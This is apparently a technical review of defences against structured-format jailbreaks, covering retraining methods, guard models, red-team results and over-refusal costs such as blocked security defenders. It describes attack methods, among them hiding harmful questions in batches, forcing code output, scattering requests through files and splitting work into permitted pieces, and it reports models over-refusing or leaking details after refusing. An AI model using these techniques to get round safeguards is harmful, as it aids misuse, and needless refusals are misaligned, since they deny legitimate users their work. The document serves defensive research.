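| With harmless requests in plain form | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| With harmless requests in the seven forms | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| With plain harmless requests and restated requests | 47.5% | 52.9% |
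| Basic WIFA: the seven forms and restated requests | 63.6% | 69.7% |

The combination made the model much safer but left over-refusal very high. Using the seven forms for harmless requests did not lower over-refusal, so the shortcut can't be the only cause. OR-Bench-Hard also tests the shortcut only indirectly, because its questions sound alarming but do not come in the seven forms. A direct test would give the model new harmless requests in those forms, but the study reports no such test.

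The researchers developed two versions of WIFA to improve on this result. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training on the same harmful examples and the 500 harmless requests in plain form. When the researchers reversed the two rounds, the refusal rate for altered harmful requests fell back to 22.2%.

### Penalizing inconsistent decisions

The other version, A-GCRT, penalizes the model for making different decisions about the same request. At each training step, the software takes three altered versions of one request. For each version it looks at the point where the model has restated the request and is about to respond, and calculates:

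score = logit of the likeliest refusal opening − logit of the likeliest answer opening

A logit is the raw number that the software converts into a token's probability. A score of 5 means that the refusal opening is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the answer opening. A negative score means that the model is leaning toward an answer. The software then adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

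penalty = 0.3 × (variance of the three scores + shortfall)

For a harmful request, the shortfall is the amount by which the average score falls below 5. For a harmless request, it is the amount by which the average lies above −5. These invented scores for a harmful request show how the two parts work together:

| Scores | Average | Variance | Shortfall | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, −1 | 3 | 8.67 | 2 | 3.2 |
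| −5, −5, −5 | −5 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 6, 5, 5 | 5.33 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the top row, the model leans toward refusing two versions and answering the third, so the variance is large. In the middle row, the model is consistently wrong, and only the shortfall penalizes it.

Qwen's over-refusal was lowest with both parts, at 17.4%, compared with 74.5% with the variance alone and 48.7% with the shortfall alone. The result also depended on the target score of 5. A target of 2.5 raised over-refusal to 29.3%, and a target of 10 raised it to 61.3%. Wu and colleagues chose 5 before they tried the alternatives, but a developer can't assume that it will suit another model.

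### Results on Qwen and Llama

| Model | Altered harmful requests refused | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, XSTest | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | 22.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5, WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 20.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5, A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1, original | 30.5% | 30.9% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1, WIFA-Boost | 46.8% | 64.3% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
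| Llama 3.1, A-GCRT | 42.2% | 38.9% | 12.9% | 63.9% |

On Qwen, WIFA-Boost had the highest refusal rate for harmful requests, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. A-GCRT made Qwen safer and reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, but increased it on XSTest.

The safety gains on Qwen are probably smaller than they look. The first column averages five kinds of rewording, and one of them, a cipher, accounts for 17 of the 25 points that A-GCRT gained. The main grader scored the original Qwen as refusing only 10% of the requests in cipher, but GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a check, scored it at 98%. Under GPT-4o's grading, A-GCRT's overall gain was 11 points, from 48.2% to 59.4%. Without the cipher, the main grader's average rises from 25% to 57% for WIFA-Boost and to 34% for A-GCRT. The fall in over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard is more certain because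 it also appeared under GPT-4o's grading (23.2% to 16.6%).

The results on Llama were weaker. WIFA-Boost gained 16 points there, compared with 42 on Qwen, and doubled over-refusal. RATIONAL, an earlier method that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, did better on Llama than WIFA-Boost on all four measures in the table. A-GCRT's gain on Llama was 12 points when trained with one collection of harmful requests and 6 with another.

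#### Attacks outside the training data

Wu and colleagues also tried 15 jailbreak methods that they had not used in training, and a method that searches for text to defeat each particular model. These are the harmful-answer rates:

| Model | 15 other methods: original / Boost / A-GCRT | Tailored search: original / Boost / A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 48.3% / 9.5% / 16.8% | 64.0% / 8.0% / 32.0% |
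| Llama 3.1 | 31.9% / 2.2% / 2.9% | 20.0% / 0% / 4.0% |
| Mistral | 61.5% / 17.4% / 17.5% | 57.3% / 18.7% / 29.3% |

This is the best evidence that WIFA teaches more than its seven forms. However, some of the 15 methods closely resemble the training forms. One is a variant of a role-play prompt used in training, and Mistral with A-GCRT still gave harmful answers to 74% of requests in that variant. The averages therefore don't show some large failures. The seven forms also don't include batches of questions or requests for programs, so a developer worried about those has to add them.

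### Learning from the answer to the plain request

WIFA has the model reuse its own answers to plain requests. Consistency training uses the same idea without the restated request or the penalty. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered in an altered one. They then trained the model to give its original refusal to the altered prompts, some of which hid a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones.

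On one set of jailbreaks, the harmful-answer rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became substantially less willing to answer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, answering an average of 75.5% across two tests. When trained with a gentler variant, which matches its internal activations instead of its words, the model answered 88.3% of these requests, but it still gave harmful answers to 38.1% of harmful requests, compared with 5.7% for the main method. The training included no harmless examples meant to limit over-refusal, and the researchers expect that adding some would help.

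Consistency training can only spread behavior that a model already has. If the model gives a harmful answer to the plain request, the training will teach it to give one to every form of that request. The developer therefore has to screen the answers to plain requests before training.

In Irpan's method, the model copies replies saved before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model write a new reply to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plain request and evaluates each token of that reply:

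token penalty = ln P(token | altered prompt, current model) − ln P(token | plain request, original model)

If the current model has a 0.8 probability of opening with "Sure", and the original model would have a 0.01 probability of doing so after the plain request, the penalty is ln(0.8 / 0.01), or about 4.4. Training then makes that opening less likely.

To test both methods, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each repaired model. The attacking models succeeded on about 97% of harmful requests against the original models. Training the two Qwen3 models on saved replies cut the success rate to 12% and 4%, and training them on new replies cut it to 0% and 1%. The paper's abstract gives an average failure rate of 13% for saved replies, but the results for individual models imply about 5%.

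The larger difference was in side effects. Training on saved replies reduced OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to single-digit scores on three tests of general ability, while training on new replies preserved much more of that ability. Writing new replies throughout training takes more computation, however. The jailbreaks mostly disguised a request with a story or a role, so the study provides little evidence about batches or enforced formats.

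### Retraining on batches

Kim and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 to refuse only the harmful question in a batch. One was supervised training, in which the models imitated replies that did this, and the other was preference training with DPO. Both methods used 500 batches of five questions, and each batch had one harmful question at a random position.

The test batches were larger than the training batches, with 12 questions each, and contained different harmful questions and a different kind of harmless one. These harmful-answer rates are averages over the positions of the harmful question:

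| Model and test | Original | Supervised training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, JailbreakBench | 41.3% | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, StrongREJECT | 49.2% | 29.8% | 0.6% |
| Phi-4, JailbreakBench | 28.3% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4, StrongREJECT | 34.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

Kim and colleagues infer that the models' main problem was a weak preference for safe replies to batches, rather than a lack of practice with them. If practice were enough, they reason, supervised training would have worked as well. But preference training also included harmful replies and trained the models to avoid them, which could explain its success whatever caused the original failure. A useful comparison would be preference training on the same questions asked one at a time. If that also made batches safe, the benefit would not depend on restoring a preference that batches had weakened.

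The repair did little harm to the models' math accuracy. Llama's accuracy went from 83.3% to 81.7% on single problems and from 76.4% to 78.7% in batches, so the model had not just learned to refuse batches. But math problems rarely sound dangerous, and the study does not report how the retrained models treat harmless questions that sound dangerous. This matters because Irpan and colleagues found that preference training often matched or beat supervised training on safety but made models refuse more harmless requests.

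The study also lacks an adaptive test, in which an attacker who knows about the repair changes the prompts to defeat it. Kim and colleagues leave this to future work. A tester could use a program to rearrange the batches or combine them with other jailbreak methods, and keep whatever works best against the retrained model. Until someone does this, the rates below 1% apply only to batches much like those in the study.

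### Writing harmless code when a refusal is impossible

Zhang and colleagues designed CodeShield for formats that exclude written refusals. It teaches a model to write harmless code unrelated to the request. If the kettle question were harmful and the format allowed only code, the model might write a program that sorts a list of names.

CodeShield uses preference training with a fixed ranking:

written refusal > unrelated harmless code > harmful code

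The ranking puts a refusal first, harmless code second, and harmful code last. It favors a refusal when the model is free to write prose, and harmless code over harmful code when the format rules out a refusal. For each of 2,000 harmful requests, the researchers picked five harmless programs at random from a large collection. They paired each program once with a refusal and once with harmful code, which gave 20,000 pairs.

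The variety matters because an attacker may be able to change the format. When forced to answer in a code format, GPT-5 often wrote a placeholder that does nothing. When the researchers excluded that placeholder, the model's harmful-answer rate on one test rose from 55% to 70%. An attacker would find it much harder to exclude thousands of ordinary programs without also excluding the harmful ones.

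The researchers compared CodeShield with preference training that used only written refusals as the better replies. The harmful-answer rates are averages over two collections of requests for malicious software:

| Model | Free to refuse: original / refusals only / CodeShield | Code enforced: original / refusals only / CodeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 28.4% / 5.4% / 2.1% | 83.1% / 77.4% / 5.6% |
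| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 71.9% / 34.3% / 22.6% | 84.3% / 45.5% / 5.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 54.5% / 9.5% / 4.8% | 66.7% / 46.6% / 7.9% |

Training on written refusals made Qwen2.5-Coder safe when it could refuse but barely helped when it had to write code. CodeShield worked in both conditions, although Qwen2.5 still gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of requests when it could refuse.

The training affected each model's programming ability differently. On two standard tests, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama 3, but rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5. The training also included 40,000 ordinary programming tasks, which probably limited the losses and may explain Qwen2.5's gain.

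Researchers tested CodeShield against an attack that adapts to its replies. After each harmless reply, another model revised the format to exclude similar code, for up to ten rounds. The highest harmful-answer rate on either collection was 12.6%, compared with 9.7% under the standard format. But the researchers counted only the reply from the final round. A real attacker would keep a harmful program from any round, so the true risk is probably higher.

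The method also has practical drawbacks. A program that receives unrelated code can't detect the refusal and may run the code. If the model mistakes an innocent request for a harmful one, the user gets a useless answer with no explanation. The programming tests contain ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often this happens. A format that includes a way to decline avoids these problems. CodeShield is therefore most useful for open models, because their developers can't control the formats that other people enforce.

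CodeShield would not repair a biased loan program either, because unrelated code would be as unhelpful to the bank as a refusal.

### Whether later training undoes a repair

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own data. Many of them want replies in a fixed format, and training for that format can weaken safety even when the data are harmless.

Okuda and Tsuruoka (2026), in *ファインチューニングにおける学習データの形式情報が LLM の安全性に与える影響* (The effect of format in fine-tuning data on LLM safety), isolated the effect of format. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,425 sets of everyday how-to instructions. The content stayed the same, but the answers came as prose, as a list or as JSON. They then gave each model 1,320 harmful requests:

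| Fine-tuning data | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| Prose | 45.1% |
| List | 61.2% |
| JSON | 72.0% |

Most of the damage occurred even with prose, perhaps because the data taught the model to answer every request with instructions. Switching from prose to JSON added 27 points. The researchers suggest that a rigid format is easy to learn, and that the model then tends to produce it rather than refuse. Llama 2 showed the same pattern at lower rates, rising from 3.3% to 22.7% with JSON. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model graded the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain, but its errors would have to vary greatly with the format to create differences this large.

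To limit the damage, Okuda and Tsuruoka used a two-stage method called ProMoT. The first stage trains a short series of numbers, placed before each prompt, to capture the format, while the model itself stays unchanged. The second stage trains the model on the data with those numbers in place, so it has less need to learn the format itself. The developer then removes the numbers. With the prose data, the harmful-answer rate was 8.8% instead of 45.1%.

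At that setting the model also learned less of the content. Harder training fixed this but made the model moderately less safe, with a rate of 13.2%. Even harder training raised the rate to 56.5%. The finished model is also not meant to produce the format on its own, so a company that needs JSON has to request or enforce it separately.

These experiments used stock models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would undo WIFA, batch training or CodeShield. It could well do so, since 1,425 harmless examples undid much of Meta's safety tuning of Llama 3.1, and the repairs use only a few hundred to a few thousand harmful requests. Recovery training also failed to protect Llama 2 from further training on harmful examples. A developer should repeat the whole safety test after any fine-tuning, including the structured requests that the repair was meant to fix.

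### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how the model fails. If it answers harmful questions in batches, preference training on batches has the strongest results. If it writes harmful code only when software enforces the format, the developer should give it a way to decline where possible and use CodeShield otherwise. If it fails on many kinds of disguise, WIFA and consistency training are better candidates, because researchers have tested both on new attacks. No study has compared all of these methods on the same model, so a developer should try at least two.

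For WIFA, the developer also has to decide how much over-refusal to accept. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests in altered forms and 1,000 harmless requests that sound alarming. At the rates for Qwen, the results would be:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 257 |
| WIFA-Boost | 36 | 560 |
| A-GCRT | 53 | 174 |

WIFA-Boost would prevent 17 more harmful answers than A-GCRT but refuse 386 more harmless requests, or about 23 for each additional harmful answer prevented. That might be acceptable for preventing instructions that could kill many people, but would be hard to justify for preventing mild insults. The test questions are deliberately difficult, so developers should redo the calculation with requests from their own service.

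Whatever the method, the training data should include harmless requests in every form that the harmful ones take. The developer should also reserve at least one form for testing, to find out whether the model has learned to recognize harmful requests or only the forms in its examples.

Combining repairs may cause new problems. A-GCRT identifies refusals by openings such as "I'm sorry", so it would need a different score for a model trained to give only explanations. The order of training can also matter, as it did for WIFA-Boost. A developer who adds CodeShield after batch training has to test both repairs in the finished model, because adding CodeShield may have undone the batch repair.

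## Checking requests and replies from outside the model

Fine-tuning a chatbot can undo a repair, but it leaves a separate guard model unchanged. A developer can also update the guard without retraining the chatbot. How well a guard handles structured requests depends on which text it reads and when.

### What a guard model reads

Suppose again that the kettle request stands in for a harmful one, and that a user puts it among eight harmless tasks or asks for the answer as code. The developer can have the guard read the prompt, the reply or both:

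| Text checked | Harmful request among other tasks | Answer written as code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Can block the request before the model replies, but must find one bad task among many | Can recognize the request, but can't check what the program does |
| Reply only | Can find a harmful answer even if the prompt disguised the question | Can check the program, but may lack its purpose |
| Both together | Can match each answer to its question | Can compare the program with the request |

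A function that turns two unnamed numbers into "yes" or "no" looks harmless when read without its prompt, because only the prompt identifies the numbers as a kettle's age and the water hardness.

A guard that checks the finished reply has the most evidence, but it makes the user wait. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token reply would take 20 seconds to appear. A streaming guard checks the text as the model writes it and stops the reply when the risk score gets too high. By then the user may have read part of the harmful answer. Stopping also cuts off the rest of the reply, so if the harmful question is the second of nine, the user loses seven harmless answers.

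### Prompt checks on batches

Kim and colleagues gave three moderation tools harmful questions alone and then in batches with harmless ones. The tools flagged these shares of the prompts:

| Prompt | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Microsoft's Azure tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 92% | 69% | 37% |
| Batch of 3 | 63% | 57% | 22% |
| Batch of 5 | 46% | 50% | 19% |
| Batch of 7 | 34% | 49% | 18% |
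| Batch of 9 | 27% | 43% | 19% |

Llama Guard 4 was by far the best on single questions, but OpenAI's tool flagged more of the batches with at least five questions. A company that compared the tools only on single questions would choose the wrong one for these batches.

The researchers also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Such filters look for the strange strings of characters that some automated attacks add to a prompt. Single harmful questions had an average perplexity of 26.9, but batches of nine averaged 6.9, below the 10.1 for ordinary math problems, so the filter would treat the batches as normal text.

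In the same study, guard models did better at judging the chatbot's replies, which they read alongside the original harmful question. Llama Guard 4 caught 90% of the replies that GPT-5.3-Chat had labeled harmful. This isn't a controlled comparison, because judging replies is a different task from judging prompts. The guard also had an advantage that a live system lacks, since the researchers already knew which question was harmful and could show it to the guard.

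#### Why one harmful question disappears

A guard that gives a single verdict on a long prompt has to combine evidence from all of it. Suppose it scores a harmful question at 0.95 and each of eight harmless ones at 0.02:

average score = (0.95 + 8 × 0.02) / 9 ≈ 0.12

A cutoff of 0.5 blocks the prompt if it is applied to the highest score, but not if it is applied to the average. The falling detection rates of language-model guards fit this pattern, although the guards don't actually calculate an average. The probe results for Llama 3.1 also fit, since the signal of harm was strong at the harmful question and weak at the end of a large batch.

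Checking every question separately would avoid the problem but require more computing. If Llama Guard 4 flags 92% of harmful questions on their own, it should catch about 92% of batches that software can split correctly. If the guard's instructions take 500 tokens and each question takes 100, one check of nine questions processes 1,400 tokens, and nine separate checks process 5,400. Saving the processed instructions for reuse would remove most of the difference.

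More checks also mean more chances for error. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless questions and its errors were independent, it would flag about 8.6% (1 − 0.99⁹) of harmless batches of nine. To flag only 1% of those batches, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about 0.11% per question, and raising the threshold for flagging to do this would make the guard miss more harmful questions.

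Splitting a prompt into parts works for numbered lists, but software can't easily separate a harmful request from a story that contains it. Some prompts also spread a harmful request over several parts that are harmless on their own, so a system that checks each part still needs to check the whole prompt.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's guards check both users' requests and the model's replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a model without safety tuning to write questions and answers for each rule, then translated, reworded and disguised these examples so that the guards would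 learn to recognize the same content in many forms.

One guard reads the prompt. The other reads the reply and estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. As training progresses, the reply guard is scored increasingly on its highest estimate so far, which harmless text later in the reply can't lower. It is trained this way because the software can't undo a decision to stop the reply.

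Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. The ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

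The prototype was too strict for real use, however, and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with kinds of attack left out of its training, it cut the harmful-answer rate from 86% to under 5%. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the computation needed. The red-teamers never attacked this version. When the improved method covered the prototype's wider set of subjects, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so covering more subjects probably means more wrongful refusals.

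Ordinary safety tuning alone left a harmful-answer rate of about 14% on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. Adding the prompt guard cut the rate to 2%, and adding the reply guard as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many red-teamers had softened their questions to get past the guards.

One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault. The system had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the reply guard flagged a reply. A company therefore has to test the software around a guard as well as the guard's accuracy.

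### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of using separate guards for the prompt and the reply. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through harmless material, such as a set of program files, and the prompt guard missed it. Others had the model replace sensitive words with harmless ones, so the reply looked safe to a guard that couldn't read the prompt. These attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the reply, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

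The researchers replaced the two guards with one that reads the prompt first and then checks the growing reply alongside it. This cost 50% more to run. To save computing, they added a cheaper first check, and in the final version this is a linear probe that uses activations the chatbot has already computed. The probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate guard model. For that traffic, the software combines the two scores:

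final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

In the comparison below, a serious break is an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious breaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
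| One guard for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the computing needed. The gain in safety over the old system is less certain. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four serious breaks, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests.

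In an estimated 1,736 hours, no red-teamer found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. But with automated tools and a great deal of effort, experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two guard models.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking it. The fairer comparison is in Cunningham and colleagues' own table, where the rate falls from 0.073% to 0.050%. They also contrast it with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but that figure came from a different system built for different rules.

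#### Keeping short harmful passages visible

The probe's training reduces the problem of averages. It averages scores over only 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. It then gives more weight to the positions that look most harmful:

weight of a position = e^(score there) / sum of e^score over all positions

Suppose one passage in a reply scores 4 and eight others score −4. The plain average is −3.1, which looks harmless, but this formula gives the harmful passage more than 99% of the weight. In use, the probe keeps a moving average and can raise an alarm at any point in the reply. It should therefore work well on batches, although the red-team results don't include a separate rate for them.

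A probe is less independent than a separate guard model because it relies on the chatbot's own activations. If a company fine-tunes the chatbot, it should test the probe again and may have to retrain it.

The rules a guard is trained on also limit what it detects. A guard whose rules cover only weapons isn't trained to flag a loan program that gives men five extra points. A guard for hate speech might miss it too, since the code contains no insult. A better check is to run the program on pairs of applicants who differ only in sex.

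### Training that judges the reply

OpenAI uses a similar idea in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training the model to give the most helpful reply it safely can, instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The training penalizes unsafe replies according to how severe the harm is and rewards indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative.

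The paper compares GPT-5, which had this training, with the earlier o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful purposes. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. The two models differ in other ways, but the method also did better in controlled experiments.

Safe-completion training judges the model's reply, which could help with structured requests because a dangerous instruction is equally dangerous in a conversation, a batch or a program. It also gives the model something safe to write when a format has no place for a refusal. But the training still depends on detecting one unsafe answer in a long reply, and the public reward models that Kim and colleagues tested got worse at this as batches grew. GPT-5.3-Chat, which OpenAI released after describing the method, still failed on many batches in April 2026. If OpenAI used safe-completion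 training for that model, the training did not prevent these failures.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a middle course. It keeps the model's refusals but adjusts its internal activity so that it adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has extra guards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser guards, for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, dated 1 September, reports how the model behaved without the extra guards on requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages:

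| Setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without a system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| On Claude.ai, with its system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The failure rate on harmful requests was about 11 times higher without the system prompt (5.33% versus 0.47%), so the Claude.ai figure may not apply to developers' own products built on the model.

In many failures, the model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. In one case it declined to name a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict, and many of these replies discouraged drug use. A guard would have to check the reply to find such details, because the prompt is the same whether or not the model adds them.

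The system card has sections on long conversations, coding agents and agents that operate a computer, but none on batches, banned words or enforced formats. It therefore doesn't establish whether version 5.1 shares the weakness that Kim and colleagues found in Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

The closest evidence comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside company that tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity guards with more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. The guards blocked requests that stated the harmful goal, so in ten cases the testers split the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of these cases produced a working attack, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical parts. A guard that checks one exchange at a time may have nothing to block in such cases.

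Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information for only two, both dual-use.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. The new version kept the division between a guarded public model and a restricted one. The September figures don't cover it.

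### The cost to legitimate users

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate guard can block more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would block 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.38% of the rest, it would block about 3,800 harmless ones.

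Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them outright, which makes each mistaken block less disruptive. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at the launch on 9 June, says that the guards were set cautiously and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The guards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic then added one guard and loosened others. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 1 July 2026) reported that a new guard blocked one known jailbreak, which had prompted US export controls, in more than 99% of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well the guard blocks other techniques. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 7 August 2026) reported that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistakes, but still barred dual-use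 work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

#### Security defenders

People who protect computer systems often need to discuss attacks. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) analyzed 2,390 requests made by defenders in a US competition where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Overall, 12.2% of the requests were refused. The refusal rate was 43.8% for making systems more secure, 34.3% for analyzing malicious software and 18.9% for responding to an incident. It was zero for reading system logs, which rarely involves attack vocabulary.

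Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Requests with those words may also have involved riskier work, so the words themselves may not explain the whole difference.

Telling the model that the work was authorized did not reduce refusals. When the researchers removed such statements from a set of prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell calls these "refused prompts", but the model answered most of them even before the statements were removed, so the result needs checking.

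A model has good reason not to rely on a user's claim to be authorized, because an attacker can type the same words. Campbell recommends that the system confirm authorization separately from the prompt. Anthropic's verification programs do this by approving organizations for the less restricted model.

Finer rules can also reduce how much legitimate work is blocked. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for weaknesses in a program's source code, which defenders usually have. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, a technique more common among attackers. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding work than Fable 5 but still more than Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cybersecurity.

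### An order of checks for a deployed system

Cheap checks should come before expensive ones, and checks on the prompt before checks on the reply:

| Order | Check | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm special permissions through the user's account, not the prompt | Approved defenders still get refusals, or a claim typed in the prompt changes the result |
| 2 | Screen the whole prompt, and each task where software can separate them | The detection rate falls as testers add harmless tasks |
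| 3 | Check the reply with its prompt as the model writes it | Text keeps arriving after an alarm, or disguised replies get through |
| 4 | Send suspicious exchanges to a stronger guard | The share sent on changes suddenly, or human reviewers overturn many blocks |
| 5 | Test generated programs before anyone uses them | Paired applicants get different decisions, or groups have very different selection rates |
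| 6 | Look for related requests across conversations | Testers assemble a harmful result from answers that every earlier check allowed |

The company should decide in advance whether to refuse a blocked request, answer it with a weaker model or have a person review it.

A log of blocked requests can show wrongful refusals, but it contains none of the harmful requests that the guards missed. To find such misses, the company can regularly send its own matched pairs through the live system, along with harmless requests in the same forms. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the chatbot, a guard or the output format, and record which check caught each harmful request. If the stronger guard or the final review starts catching requests that the prompt check used to catch, the prompt check has weakened, even if no harmful answer has reached a user.
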